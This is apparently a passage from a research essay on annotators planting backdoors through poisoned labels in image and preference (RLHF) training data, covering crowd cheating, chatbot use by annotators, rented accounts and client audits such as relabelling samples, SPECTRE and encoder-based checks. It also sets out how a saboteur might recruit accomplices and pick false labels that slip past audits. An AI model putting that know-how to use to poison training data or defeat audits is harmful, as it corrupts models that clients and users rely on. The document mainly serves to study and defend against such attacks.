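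A lack of known cases would be weak evidence that nobody has tried. A model with a backdoor passes ordinary tests, so the client has no reason to look for one. If the client finds a few wrong labels, they look like the mistakes it expects from tired annotators. A client or vendor that caught a saboteur would also have little to gain by announcing it.

The absence of reported attacks is stronger evidence against many attacks than against one. Suppose someone would discover and publicise 5% of planted backdoors. A single attack would then stay secret 95% of the time, so the absence of reports would be almost no evidence against it, whereas 50 attacks would all stay secret only about 8% of the time. But nobody knows the real discovery rate, and if it were 1%, all 50 would stay secret about 61% of the time.

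### Cheating for pay

Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, paid 1,000 workers 20 cents each to fill in a survey about themselves and their recent tasks. They left some of the platform's quality controls off to see how workers would behave. In the survey, 432 workers failed at least one of two simple attention checks. Of the 568 who passed both, only 335 answered everything properly. Five experts sorted the other 665 workers into types, placing some in two.

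| Type | What they did | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Fast deceivers | Pasted the same text into several boxes or typed gibberish | Nearly 60% of the 432 who failed a check |
| Rule breakers | Gave partial answers, such as too few keywords | About 65% of the 233 who passed the checks but answered badly |
| Smart deceivers | Gave worthless answers in the right format, to get past automatic checks | About 13% of the 665, and over 20% of the 233 |
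| Gold standard preys | Answered properly but failed a check, probably through inattention | Just over 6% |
| Ineligible workers | Ignored a stated requirement, such as having done five earlier tasks | About 2.5% |

The smart deceivers are the most relevant to sabotage because they took care to pass the checks. At least 47 of them passed both, about one in twelve of everyone who passed. Ordinary cheats can therefore already get past checks, which is part of what a backdoor attacker must do. But these cheats were only after a 20-cent payment, and anyone who read their answers could see the problem (some gave "one, two, three" as keywords describing a task), whereas a backdoor attacker's answers would nearly all be correct.

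Gadiraju and colleagues also warn that nobody can tell a worker's intentions from the answers alone. Some of the rule breakers may simply have been bored. The mix of types would probably also differ in a labelling job, since most survey questions have no right answer to check against.

Of the 665 people who answered badly, 351 gave an acceptable answer to the first open-ended question. Over 30% of those 351 first slipped at their second answer, and about as many at their fourth. An entry test would therefore have missed many of them, even though they weren't hiding a plan.

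Poor work is still common. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and language models interpret the word "they", had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. A client used to throwing away half its data is unlikely to suspect an attack when it finds a few wrong labels.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

The newest form of cheating is to have a language model do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave Mechanical Turk workers a summarising task and estimated from their keystrokes and writing that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. This is probably the Swiss study behind the 46% that TechRadar mentions, which would make that figure the top of an estimated range. A second study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023),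 put the rate at about 30%. The rate roughly halved when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made copying and pasting harder.

More recent estimates differ widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave a short survey to 250 people in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected AI use in under 10% of cases on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Everyone they recruited had an approval rate above 98%, so this common entry requirement did little to keep AI users out. But they could not confirm their suspicions, and they counted anyone who seemed to have used AI for even one written answer.

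*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured AI use directly, by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, they did so in only 1% of submissions, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted work. The true rate may be higher, because many of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which pushes the estimate up. This is the best measurement so far, and it suggests that the alarming figures come from particular tasks and platforms.

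The findings on quality checks are less reassuring. Clients approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, almost the same share as of the rest. In 60 cases, workers used ChatGPT although the instructions visibly prohibited it, and clients paid for all 60. More than half the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which resemble labelling much more than essays do. Prolific's AI detector covers only open-ended answers.

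Expert contractors risk more by cheating. In September 2026 Cox reported that several people working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of the work. Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, which says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. A contractor said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". This shows that reviewers do catch people, but not how many they miss. The reviewers may not use AI-detection software, because their instructions describe it as unreliable.

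### Several annotators, one model

Suppose three annotators answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of items. Now suppose two of them put every question to the same chatbot, which is also right 90% of the time and gives both the same answer. Their shared answer is always the majority, so 10% of the final labels are wrong, the same error rate as a single annotator's.

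The agreement scores would look better than before. The two annotators who use the chatbot always agree with each other and agree with the third 82% of the time, so they average 91% while the third averages 82%. A client that dismissed whoever agreed least would lose the only person doing the work. Cohen's kappa wouldn't fix this, because it corrects for agreement by chance. Dawid and Skene's method would tend to rate the pair as nearly perfect and attribute every disagreement to the third annotator's errors.

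There is some evidence that AI-written answers converge like this. Veselovsky and colleagues found that they were high-quality but homogeneous. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had seen AI-generated text in their data, and 14 of the 44 had noticed that different workers gave very similar answers. Both findings concern writing, and the effect could be smaller for labels such as "truck", which people rarely need help with.

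The more annotators use the same chatbot, the more often its answers would decide a vote. If it supplied 1% of answers, spread evenly, two or more of the three answers to an item would come from it only 0.03% of the time. That would rise to 22% of the time if it supplied 30% of answers, and to 90% if it supplied 80%. Heavy users may also favour the same jobs, in which case they would label the same items more often than an even spread implies.

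Shared chatbots also make colluding groups harder to spot. Kleindessner and Awasthi's method relies on colluders making the same mistakes, but people who consult the same chatbot also make the same mistakes. A client that finds pairs of annotators with matching mistakes must still work out whether any are dangerous. An attacker who controlled the chatbot's answers could determine several annotators' votes at once. Labels from a conventionally backdoored model pass on almost none of the backdoor, so he would have to make the chatbot mislabel the particular photographs that a label-only attack requires.

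### Rented accounts and dishonest work for hire

A person who wants several votes needs several accounts, and there seems to be a market for them. Moss describes click farms, people who rent accounts and influencers who sell "fraud courses" in *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*. Moss works for CloudResearch, which recruits and vets research participants and so benefits if clients are worried. Moss is also writing about surveys rather than labelling. This is reasonable evidence that people can rent accounts, but it doesn't show how many annotators do.

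A rented account would be valuable to an attacker because it comes with a work history. In their Brexit project, Rizoiu and colleagues admitted only accounts with 1,000 completed tasks and a high approval rate. Renting several such accounts would save an attacker the months it could take to build those records himself.

An attacker could also pay real workers. In *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously*, Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2015) hired people through one crowdsourcing task to attack another, and about a third were willing to comply with the attacking task. Dishonest crowd work is an established business. In *Behavioral Analysis of Review Fraud*, Kaghazgaran, Caverlee and Alfifi traced fake Amazon reviews to writers hired on crowdsourcing sites. Their reviews often seemed legitimate, but their behaviour differed significantly from that of ordinary reviewers.

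Recruiting strangers is risky, though. If a third of those he approaches accept, an attacker who needs five accomplices must approach about 15 people, and about ten will refuse. If each person who refuses has a 10% chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does is only about 35%. If he rented five accounts instead, fewer people would know what he was doing.

### Surveillance and trust

Ordinary workers don't necessarily exploit a weakness when someone shows it to them. Checco and colleagues had 244 workers from 46 countries read reviews of shoes and clothes and decide whether each one complained about size, fit or neither. Each page had five questions, one of them a gold question with a known answer. Some workers did the job as usual, while others had a browser tool that marked the gold question on every page.

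Workers with the tool spent longer on the gold questions but about the same time overall. Their average accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers without it. After the first three pages, when they had seen that the tool worked, they got 92% of the ordinary questions right, compared with 64% in the other group. A third group, whose tool missed a third of the gold questions and was unsure about another third, did no better than workers without one.

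Checco and colleagues suggest that workers did better because they were no longer worrying about hidden tests. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on that explanation. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 66% to 89% across all pages, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, probably because there were few answers. The workers also knew they were in an experiment.

Checco and colleagues argue more broadly that surveillance encourages workers to resist it. With gold questions, any item could cost a worker his pay, and a single mistake counts for far more than the rest of his work. They cite research linking electronic monitoring with lower trust in management, and expect some workers to look for ways around the monitoring. They want clients to build longer relationships with workers and offer better ways to settle disputes. Keeping the same workers for longer would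 also make gold questions harder to recognise, because the client would repeat them less often.

Someone concerned about security can accept all this and still want the tests. Trust may win over a worker who cheats because he feels unfairly treated, but an annotator who joined to plant a backdoor would benefit from fewer checks, and long service would give him a larger share of the votes. The same browser tool would also help him. Checco and colleagues used the records of a real job with 230 workers to simulate people who skipped questions that the tool didn't mark. They could ignore about half the questions and still stay above the 70% pass mark. However, the simulation assumed that every worker shared information, and Checco and colleagues estimate that if only a tenth did, workers would save hardly any time.

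A client can make collusion harder without watching annotators more closely or burdening honest ones, by assigning work at random and giving prompt writing and ranking to different people. It can also let annotators appeal when they fail a gold question, which would clear some of the honest people whom the tests wrongly flag.

### Who would want to plant a backdoor

Many annotators have reason to be angry. Sama laid off more than 1,000 people in Nairobi in April 2026 after Meta ended its contract, according to Arends. The woman Arends interviewed had worked there for over a decade and earned about $230 a month before tax. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 American data workers. Their median wage was $15 an hour, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and about half believed they were training AI to replace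 other people's jobs.

All of this helps explain why honest people make mistakes, but none of it is evidence of sabotage. In the same survey, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't properly trained for, and more than half of those given a time estimate for each task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. A client that treated the resulting errors as malice would be punishing people for conditions it helped create.

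A backdoor is also a poor form of revenge, because the annotator may never learn whether it worked. Choosing bad replies is much simpler. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the saboteur who spoke to Cox as saying of this, "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse". An annotator with political motives usually has little reason to plant a backdoor either, because someone who wants a chatbot to favour a party wants every user to see the effect, not only those who enter a secret trigger.

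The people with the most to gain are those who could use the trigger later, such as a criminal who wants to get past a filter or a state that wants a camera system to miss its agents. Money would hardly stop them, because an annotator on $15 an hour would earn $1,065 for the roughly 71 hours it would take to label the 2,127 poisoned comparisons in Rando and Tramèr's attack. Their difficulty would be getting the right job, receiving the right items and staying long enough, and the client might never deploy the model.

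Such an attacker would often have an easier route. If the developer trains on web pages, he can publish poisoned text without a labelling job. If he only wants a chatbot to answer one forbidden request, he can try to jailbreak the finished model. A labelling job makes more sense when the developer's data never appears online, such as photographs from its own cameras, or when he wants to influence rankings that only annotators produce. Even then, a state would probably do better to bribe one reviewer who can overwrite the final labels than a group of annotators who might be outvoted.

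## Checks a client can run on the delivered labels

A client that doubts its vendor's agreement score can check the labels directly. It has the photographs, so before training it can pay someone else to review them or run software over them. Quality-control researchers favour such checks because they want better estimates of ordinary error. Jha and colleagues also favour them, and urge clients to defend themselves against attacks like their own.

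### Relabelling a sample

Suppose the client draws photographs at random from a delivered set of 50,000 and has an unconnected firm label them again. If a share $c$ of the labels is corrupt, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one corrupt label when its size is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-c)}.$$

That comes to 149 photographs for a 2% corruption and 498 for 0.6%.

Honest work contains wrong labels too, so finding one proves little. The client has to work out whether there are more than there should be, and the usual samples are too small for that. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, calculated the margin of error for a batch of 1,000 items with 5% of the labels wrong. The margin is 4 percentage points if the client checks 100 items and 2.75 if it checks 200. Either margin is wide enough to hide the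 corruption of 2% of the labels.

One recommended method is acceptance sampling, which comes from factory inspection. The client sets an acceptable error rate and an unacceptable one, then checks enough labels to tell the two apart. In a strict plan with rates of 1% and 3%, the client checks 428 labels from a batch of 1,000 and rejects the batch if more than eight are wrong. It can often save work by checking labels one at a time and stopping once the result is clear. On a language dataset with errors in 6.4% of its sentences, this took 92 checks on average instead of 585.

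However, the strict plan guarantees nothing about error rates between 1% and 3%. An attacker who adds 0.6 percentage points to an honest error rate of 1% raises the total to 1.6%, which is within that range.

The table shows roughly how many photographs the second firm must relabel to catch a corrupted set 80% of the time, while wrongly accusing an honest vendor at most 5% of the time. In the last column, the client sorts the photographs into ten piles by delivered label, checks the same number from each and looks for a pile with too many errors. The label changes follow the proportions that Dey and Islam counted in the largest truck-to-deer attack.

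| Corrupt labels | Honest error rate | Random sample | Equal sample from each pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 300 | 300 |
| 0.6% | 1% | 2,100 | 1,500 |
| 2% | 5% | 900 | 600 |
| 0.6% | 5% | 9,400 | 4,000 |

Sampling each pile separately helps because the changes are concentrated. Three hundred false labels are 0.6% of the collection, but about 242 of them are "deer" labels, which make up 4.6% of the deer pile. A random sample of the whole collection dilutes them with photographs from the other piles. The advantage disappears when honest errors are rare and the corruption is large, because a small random sample is then enough, and checking ten piles gives ten chances of a false alarm.

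The client should also record what each mislabelled photograph shows. After the 300-label attack, a sample of 100 photographs labelled as deer would include about four trucks. With honest labelling, perhaps one such sample in ten would include a truck.

At 210 photographs an hour, a sample of 1,500 takes one person about a day, and 9,400 takes more than a working week. The second firm also makes mistakes. If it is right 90% of the time, it will disagree with about 240 of 2,100 labels, which the client's own staff must then settle. That is still far fewer than the 13,000 ratings that the theorem by Steinhardt and colleagues could require. However, relabelling a sample only detects a problem and doesn't clean the rest of the data.

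The client needs to draw the sample after delivery, so that the vendor can't take special care with those photographs, and to check that the second firm doesn't use the same subcontractor as the first. Even then, the attack by Xu and colleagues would probably go undetected. Its 45 false labels make up under 1% of the target class, and if honest mistakes affect 1% of labels, the client would have to relabel about 18,000 photographs to detect the attack reliably.

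### Keeping the annotators' identities

If every label carries a code for its annotator, a client that finds one false label can check that annotator's other labels for more. The client doesn't need to know annotators' names to do this.

Suppose 50 annotators label 1,000 photographs each, with one label per photograph, and five of them plant 60 false labels each, for a total of 300. Each of the five has then falsified 6% of his labels. If the client confirms that one of them called a truck a deer, that error alone doesn't justify dismissing him, because honest annotators also make mistakes, but it does justify relabelling 100 more of his photographs. The client would expect to find about seven errors, compared with one for an honest annotator.

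Once the client is convinced, it can drop all of that annotator's labels without having to find the other false ones individually. It loses about 940 good labels along with the 60 bad ones, or 2% of the collection in all, and can pay someone else to replace them.

When three annotators label each photograph and the majority label is used, a wrong final label usually means that two of them chose the same wrong answer. Honest annotators sometimes do this, but a hundred annotators form 4,950 pairs, so the same pair should rarely do it twice. A pair that does may be colluding, or both may be asking the same chatbot.

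A client that receives only combined labels can't do any of this. It can correct the errors it finds, but to remove the rest it has to relabel all 50,000 photographs or send them back. It also can't recount the votes to catch a dishonest reviewer.

Unless the client collects the answers through its own software, a hostile vendor could falsify the annotator codes. It could spread the 300 false labels over all fifty codes, six to each, so that every annotator would look normal.

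### Searching the trained model for false labels

A client can also use software to look for false labels. The older methods start by training a model on the delivered labels. Just before the model assigns a class to a photograph, it reduces the photograph to a short list of numbers, called its features. Photographs that the model treats as similar have similar features. If some photographs labelled "deer" have features unlike those of the rest, their labels may be false.

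Jha and colleagues tried three such methods on FLIP. K-means splits each class into two groups and looks for a suspicious one. PCA flags photographs that stand out along the direction in which a class varies most. SPECTRE estimates the normal spread of each class in a way that a minority of odd photographs can't distort much, and flags photographs that deviate from that spread. After removing the photographs each method flagged, Jha and colleagues trained a new model on the rest. The table shows how often the trigger still worked.

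| Trigger and changed labels | No defence | K-means | PCA | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple, 300 | 54.9% | 55.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| Ripple, 1,000 | 99.4% | 96.3% | 98.4% | 1.3% |
| Corner patches, 300 | 95.3% | 86.5% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Corner patches, 1,000 | 99.5% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 0.7% |

SPECTRE, a published defence that Jha and colleagues recommend, already stops FLIP in its original setting. This weakens FLIP as the best example for the security view, provided that clients run the defence.

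A client can't easily decide how many photographs to delete, because SPECTRE bases that number on the number of false labels, which the client doesn't know. Dey and Islam therefore had it delete a fixed 20% of every class, or 10,000 photographs in all. This again worked on the truck-to-deer attack, cutting the success rate from 99.7% to 1.0%, but about 8,500 of the deleted photographs had correct labels. On the dog-to-cat attack, the trigger still worked 51.3% of the time after the same deletion.

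### Comparing the labels with an outside encoder

Dey and Islam suspected that these methods perform poorly because they rely on a model that has already learned the false labels. To test this, they changed only the features the method used.

They took the new features from DINOv2, a public image encoder, which is a network that turns a photograph into a list of numbers. Its makers trained it without labels, and Dey and Islam didn't train it further, so the client's labels couldn't influence it. For each photograph they found the 20 others with the most similar features and calculated

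$$d = \frac{\text{neighbours with a different label}}{20}.$$

A truck labelled "deer" will mostly have neighbours labelled "truck", so its score will be close to 1.

The AUROC of the neighbour test is the probability that the test gives a randomly chosen false label a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the dog-to-cat attack, the test's AUROC was 0.546 with features from the poisoned model and 0.967 with features from DINOv2.

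When the same small network was trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels, the test scored 0.995, so the earlier result was caused by the false labels and not by the network producing poor features. To fit the false labels, the poisoned model had learned to treat the mislabelled dogs as cats, so comparing them with their neighbours no longer exposed them.

For the defence itself, Dey and Islam mostly used a different test. They averaged the DINOv2 features of all photographs with a given label to get a prototype for that class, then recalculated it without the 20% of photographs furthest from it. Each photograph gets the score

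$$p = \max_c \langle f, \mu_c \rangle - \langle f, \mu_{y} \rangle,$$

where $f$ is its list of features, $\mu_c$ is the prototype of class $c$, $y$ is the label it was given, and the angle brackets measure similarity. The score is zero if the photograph fits its own label best, as more than nine in ten do. It is high if another class fits much better.

They deleted the highest-scoring photographs and trained a new model on the rest. On the truck-to-deer attack this meant deleting 2,981 photographs, or 6%.

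| Attack | No defence | SPECTRE | Encoder audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 99.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | 94.7% | 51.3% | 24.3% |
| Cat to dog | 94.4% | not reported | 24.4% |
| Car to truck | 99.4% | not reported | 24.6% |

For trucks and deer, the audit removed the backdoor and returned accuracy on ordinary photographs to 92.2%, close to the 92.6% of a model trained on correct labels. Running the audit's encoder, scoring the photographs and training the final model took only 8% longer than training alone. SPECTRE took twice as long as training alone, because the client must first train a model just to examine it.

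On the three harder pairs, about a quarter of the attack survived. Some dogs look enough like cats that a false label doesn't stand out among their neighbours. Dey and Islam counted how many photographs of one class could be given the other label and still have at least half their neighbours agree. They found 265 such dogs, 82 such cats and 72 such cars, but no trucks that could pass for deer. Of the 90 possible pairs, 29 had no such photographs. The check may stop attacks on those 29 pairs, but they tested only one of them, truck to deer.

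### How far to trust the audit

The audit with the better detection score didn't always produce the safer model. Dey and Islam compared their prototype audit with Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, on the same DINOv2 features. On the dog-to-cat attack, Confident Learning scored slightly higher on detection, with an AUROC of 0.959 against 0.951. But when both methods deleted the same number of photographs, the trigger worked 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the prototype audit. AUROC measures the ranking of all 50,000 photographs, while the client deletes only the few thousand ranked most suspicious. A client choosing between audits should therefore plant a backdoor of its own and see which leaves the safest model.

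An attacker who knows about the audit can also choose false labels that score low on it. When Dey and Islam simulated this for dogs and cats, the prototype audit found 1.4% of the false labels. The neighbour test, which had done worse in most of the earlier comparisons, found 58.5% of the same labels. In a further test, the attacker could target either method and the client deleted 5% of the data. The trigger then worked 14% to 24% of the time, only four or five percentage points less than if the client had deleted nothing.

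This disguise greatly weakened the backdoor, though. Those figures imply that even without any deletions it worked less than 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary attack. For trucks and deer, an attacker who kept every false label below the neighbour test's cut-off had no working backdoor. The attacker here could choose which photographs to mislabel but didn't redesign the attack around the audit, so a more capable one might do better.

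All of these results come from one set of small photographs, one network, one working trigger and 1,500 changed labels. Nobody has reported how well the audit works with 300 changes, or with the 45 in Xu and colleagues' attack. This gap matters because their attack may be a greater threat to clients than FLIP. When Xu and colleagues designed both attacks without matching the client's network and then trained a large vision transformer, their attack succeeded every time with 1% of the labels changed, while FLIP succeeded 3.4% of the time with 3% changed.

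DINOv2 can also classify 96.3% of CIFAR-10's photographs of dogs, trucks and other everyday things correctly just by comparing them with their labelled neighbours, so a client with similar photographs hardly needs annotators. The clients who depend most on annotators have medical scans, satellite pictures or factory images, where a general encoder may not group the classes properly. Dey and Islam didn't test any of these.

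In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) provide some evidence from medical scans that influence functions, which estimate how much each training example changes a model's predictions, can help identify false labels. After they falsified 20% of the labels in one class, the mislabelled scans consistently had higher influence scores. But a backdoor needs far less corruption than this, and the method relies on a model trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam found the older defences weakest when they relied on such a model.

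It would also be better to have people look at the suspicious photographs than to delete them. On the truck-to-deer attack, only 69 of the 1,419 most suspicious photographs had correct labels, so in a sample of 20, about 19 would have false labels, and nearly all of those would be trucks. A reviewer would notice the attack within minutes. On the dog-to-cat attack, about eight in 20 would have false labels. If the client had annotator codes, it could then check who had supplied the false labels. Dey and Islam tested only deletion, so nobody has measured how much of the backdoor this kind of review would remove.

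### What carries over to preference data

Relabelling is much less useful when annotators choose between two chatbot replies because, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, these comparisons have no true answer to check an annotator against. A client can still ask a second person to rank the same replies and see whether the two people agree less often than usual. But if honest people agree 63% of the time, as in Anthropic's data, reversing 5% of the rankings lowers agreement only to 61.7%. Detecting that drop would take about 8,600 second rankings, a fifth of the number of harmlessness comparisons that Rando and Tramèr used.

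Annotator codes help far more with rankings than with photographs. If one worker reversed half of his rankings, his agreement with others would fall to 50%, and the client could detect this 80% of the time by having other workers repeat about 90 of his rankings. Checking the 20 workers who produced most of Anthropic's data would take about 1,800 repeat rankings and would wrongly flag about one honest worker. The check would not reliably catch a worker who reversed only a tenth of his rankings, because that would take about 2,200 repeat rankings and the 20 workers made only about 1,700 harmlessness comparisons each on average.

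Dropping annotators is also riskier with preference data. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from human feedback data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. A client that does this routinely may change its chatbot more than a saboteur would. Odd rankings can also have innocent causes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that contractors' working conditions may systematically distort their choices.

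Gold questions can be used for ranking tasks too, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how to use them to encourage careful work. However, these questions won't contain the attacker's trigger.

*SAFER* (2025) lists three automatic filters, COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM, and adds a method that looks for the features inside a reward model that matter most for safety. But Yang and colleagues note that researchers studying unreliable preferences mostly assume random errors, not an attacker who selects the comparisons. The reward-based detectors in *The Alignment Illusion* reached an AUROC of only 0.657 to 0.670 against deliberate poisoning of an image generator's preference data.

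*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) is the study most similar to the photograph audits. It describes an experiment on Anthropic's helpfulness data with reversed rankings that favoured long or flattering replies. Influence functions detected these rankings better than every other method compared, but only with a validation set built for the purpose. To find a backdoor the same way, the client would presumably need examples that contain the trigger. If the client knows who wrote each prompt, it could look for words or phrases that one annotator uses unusually often and test those as possible triggers.
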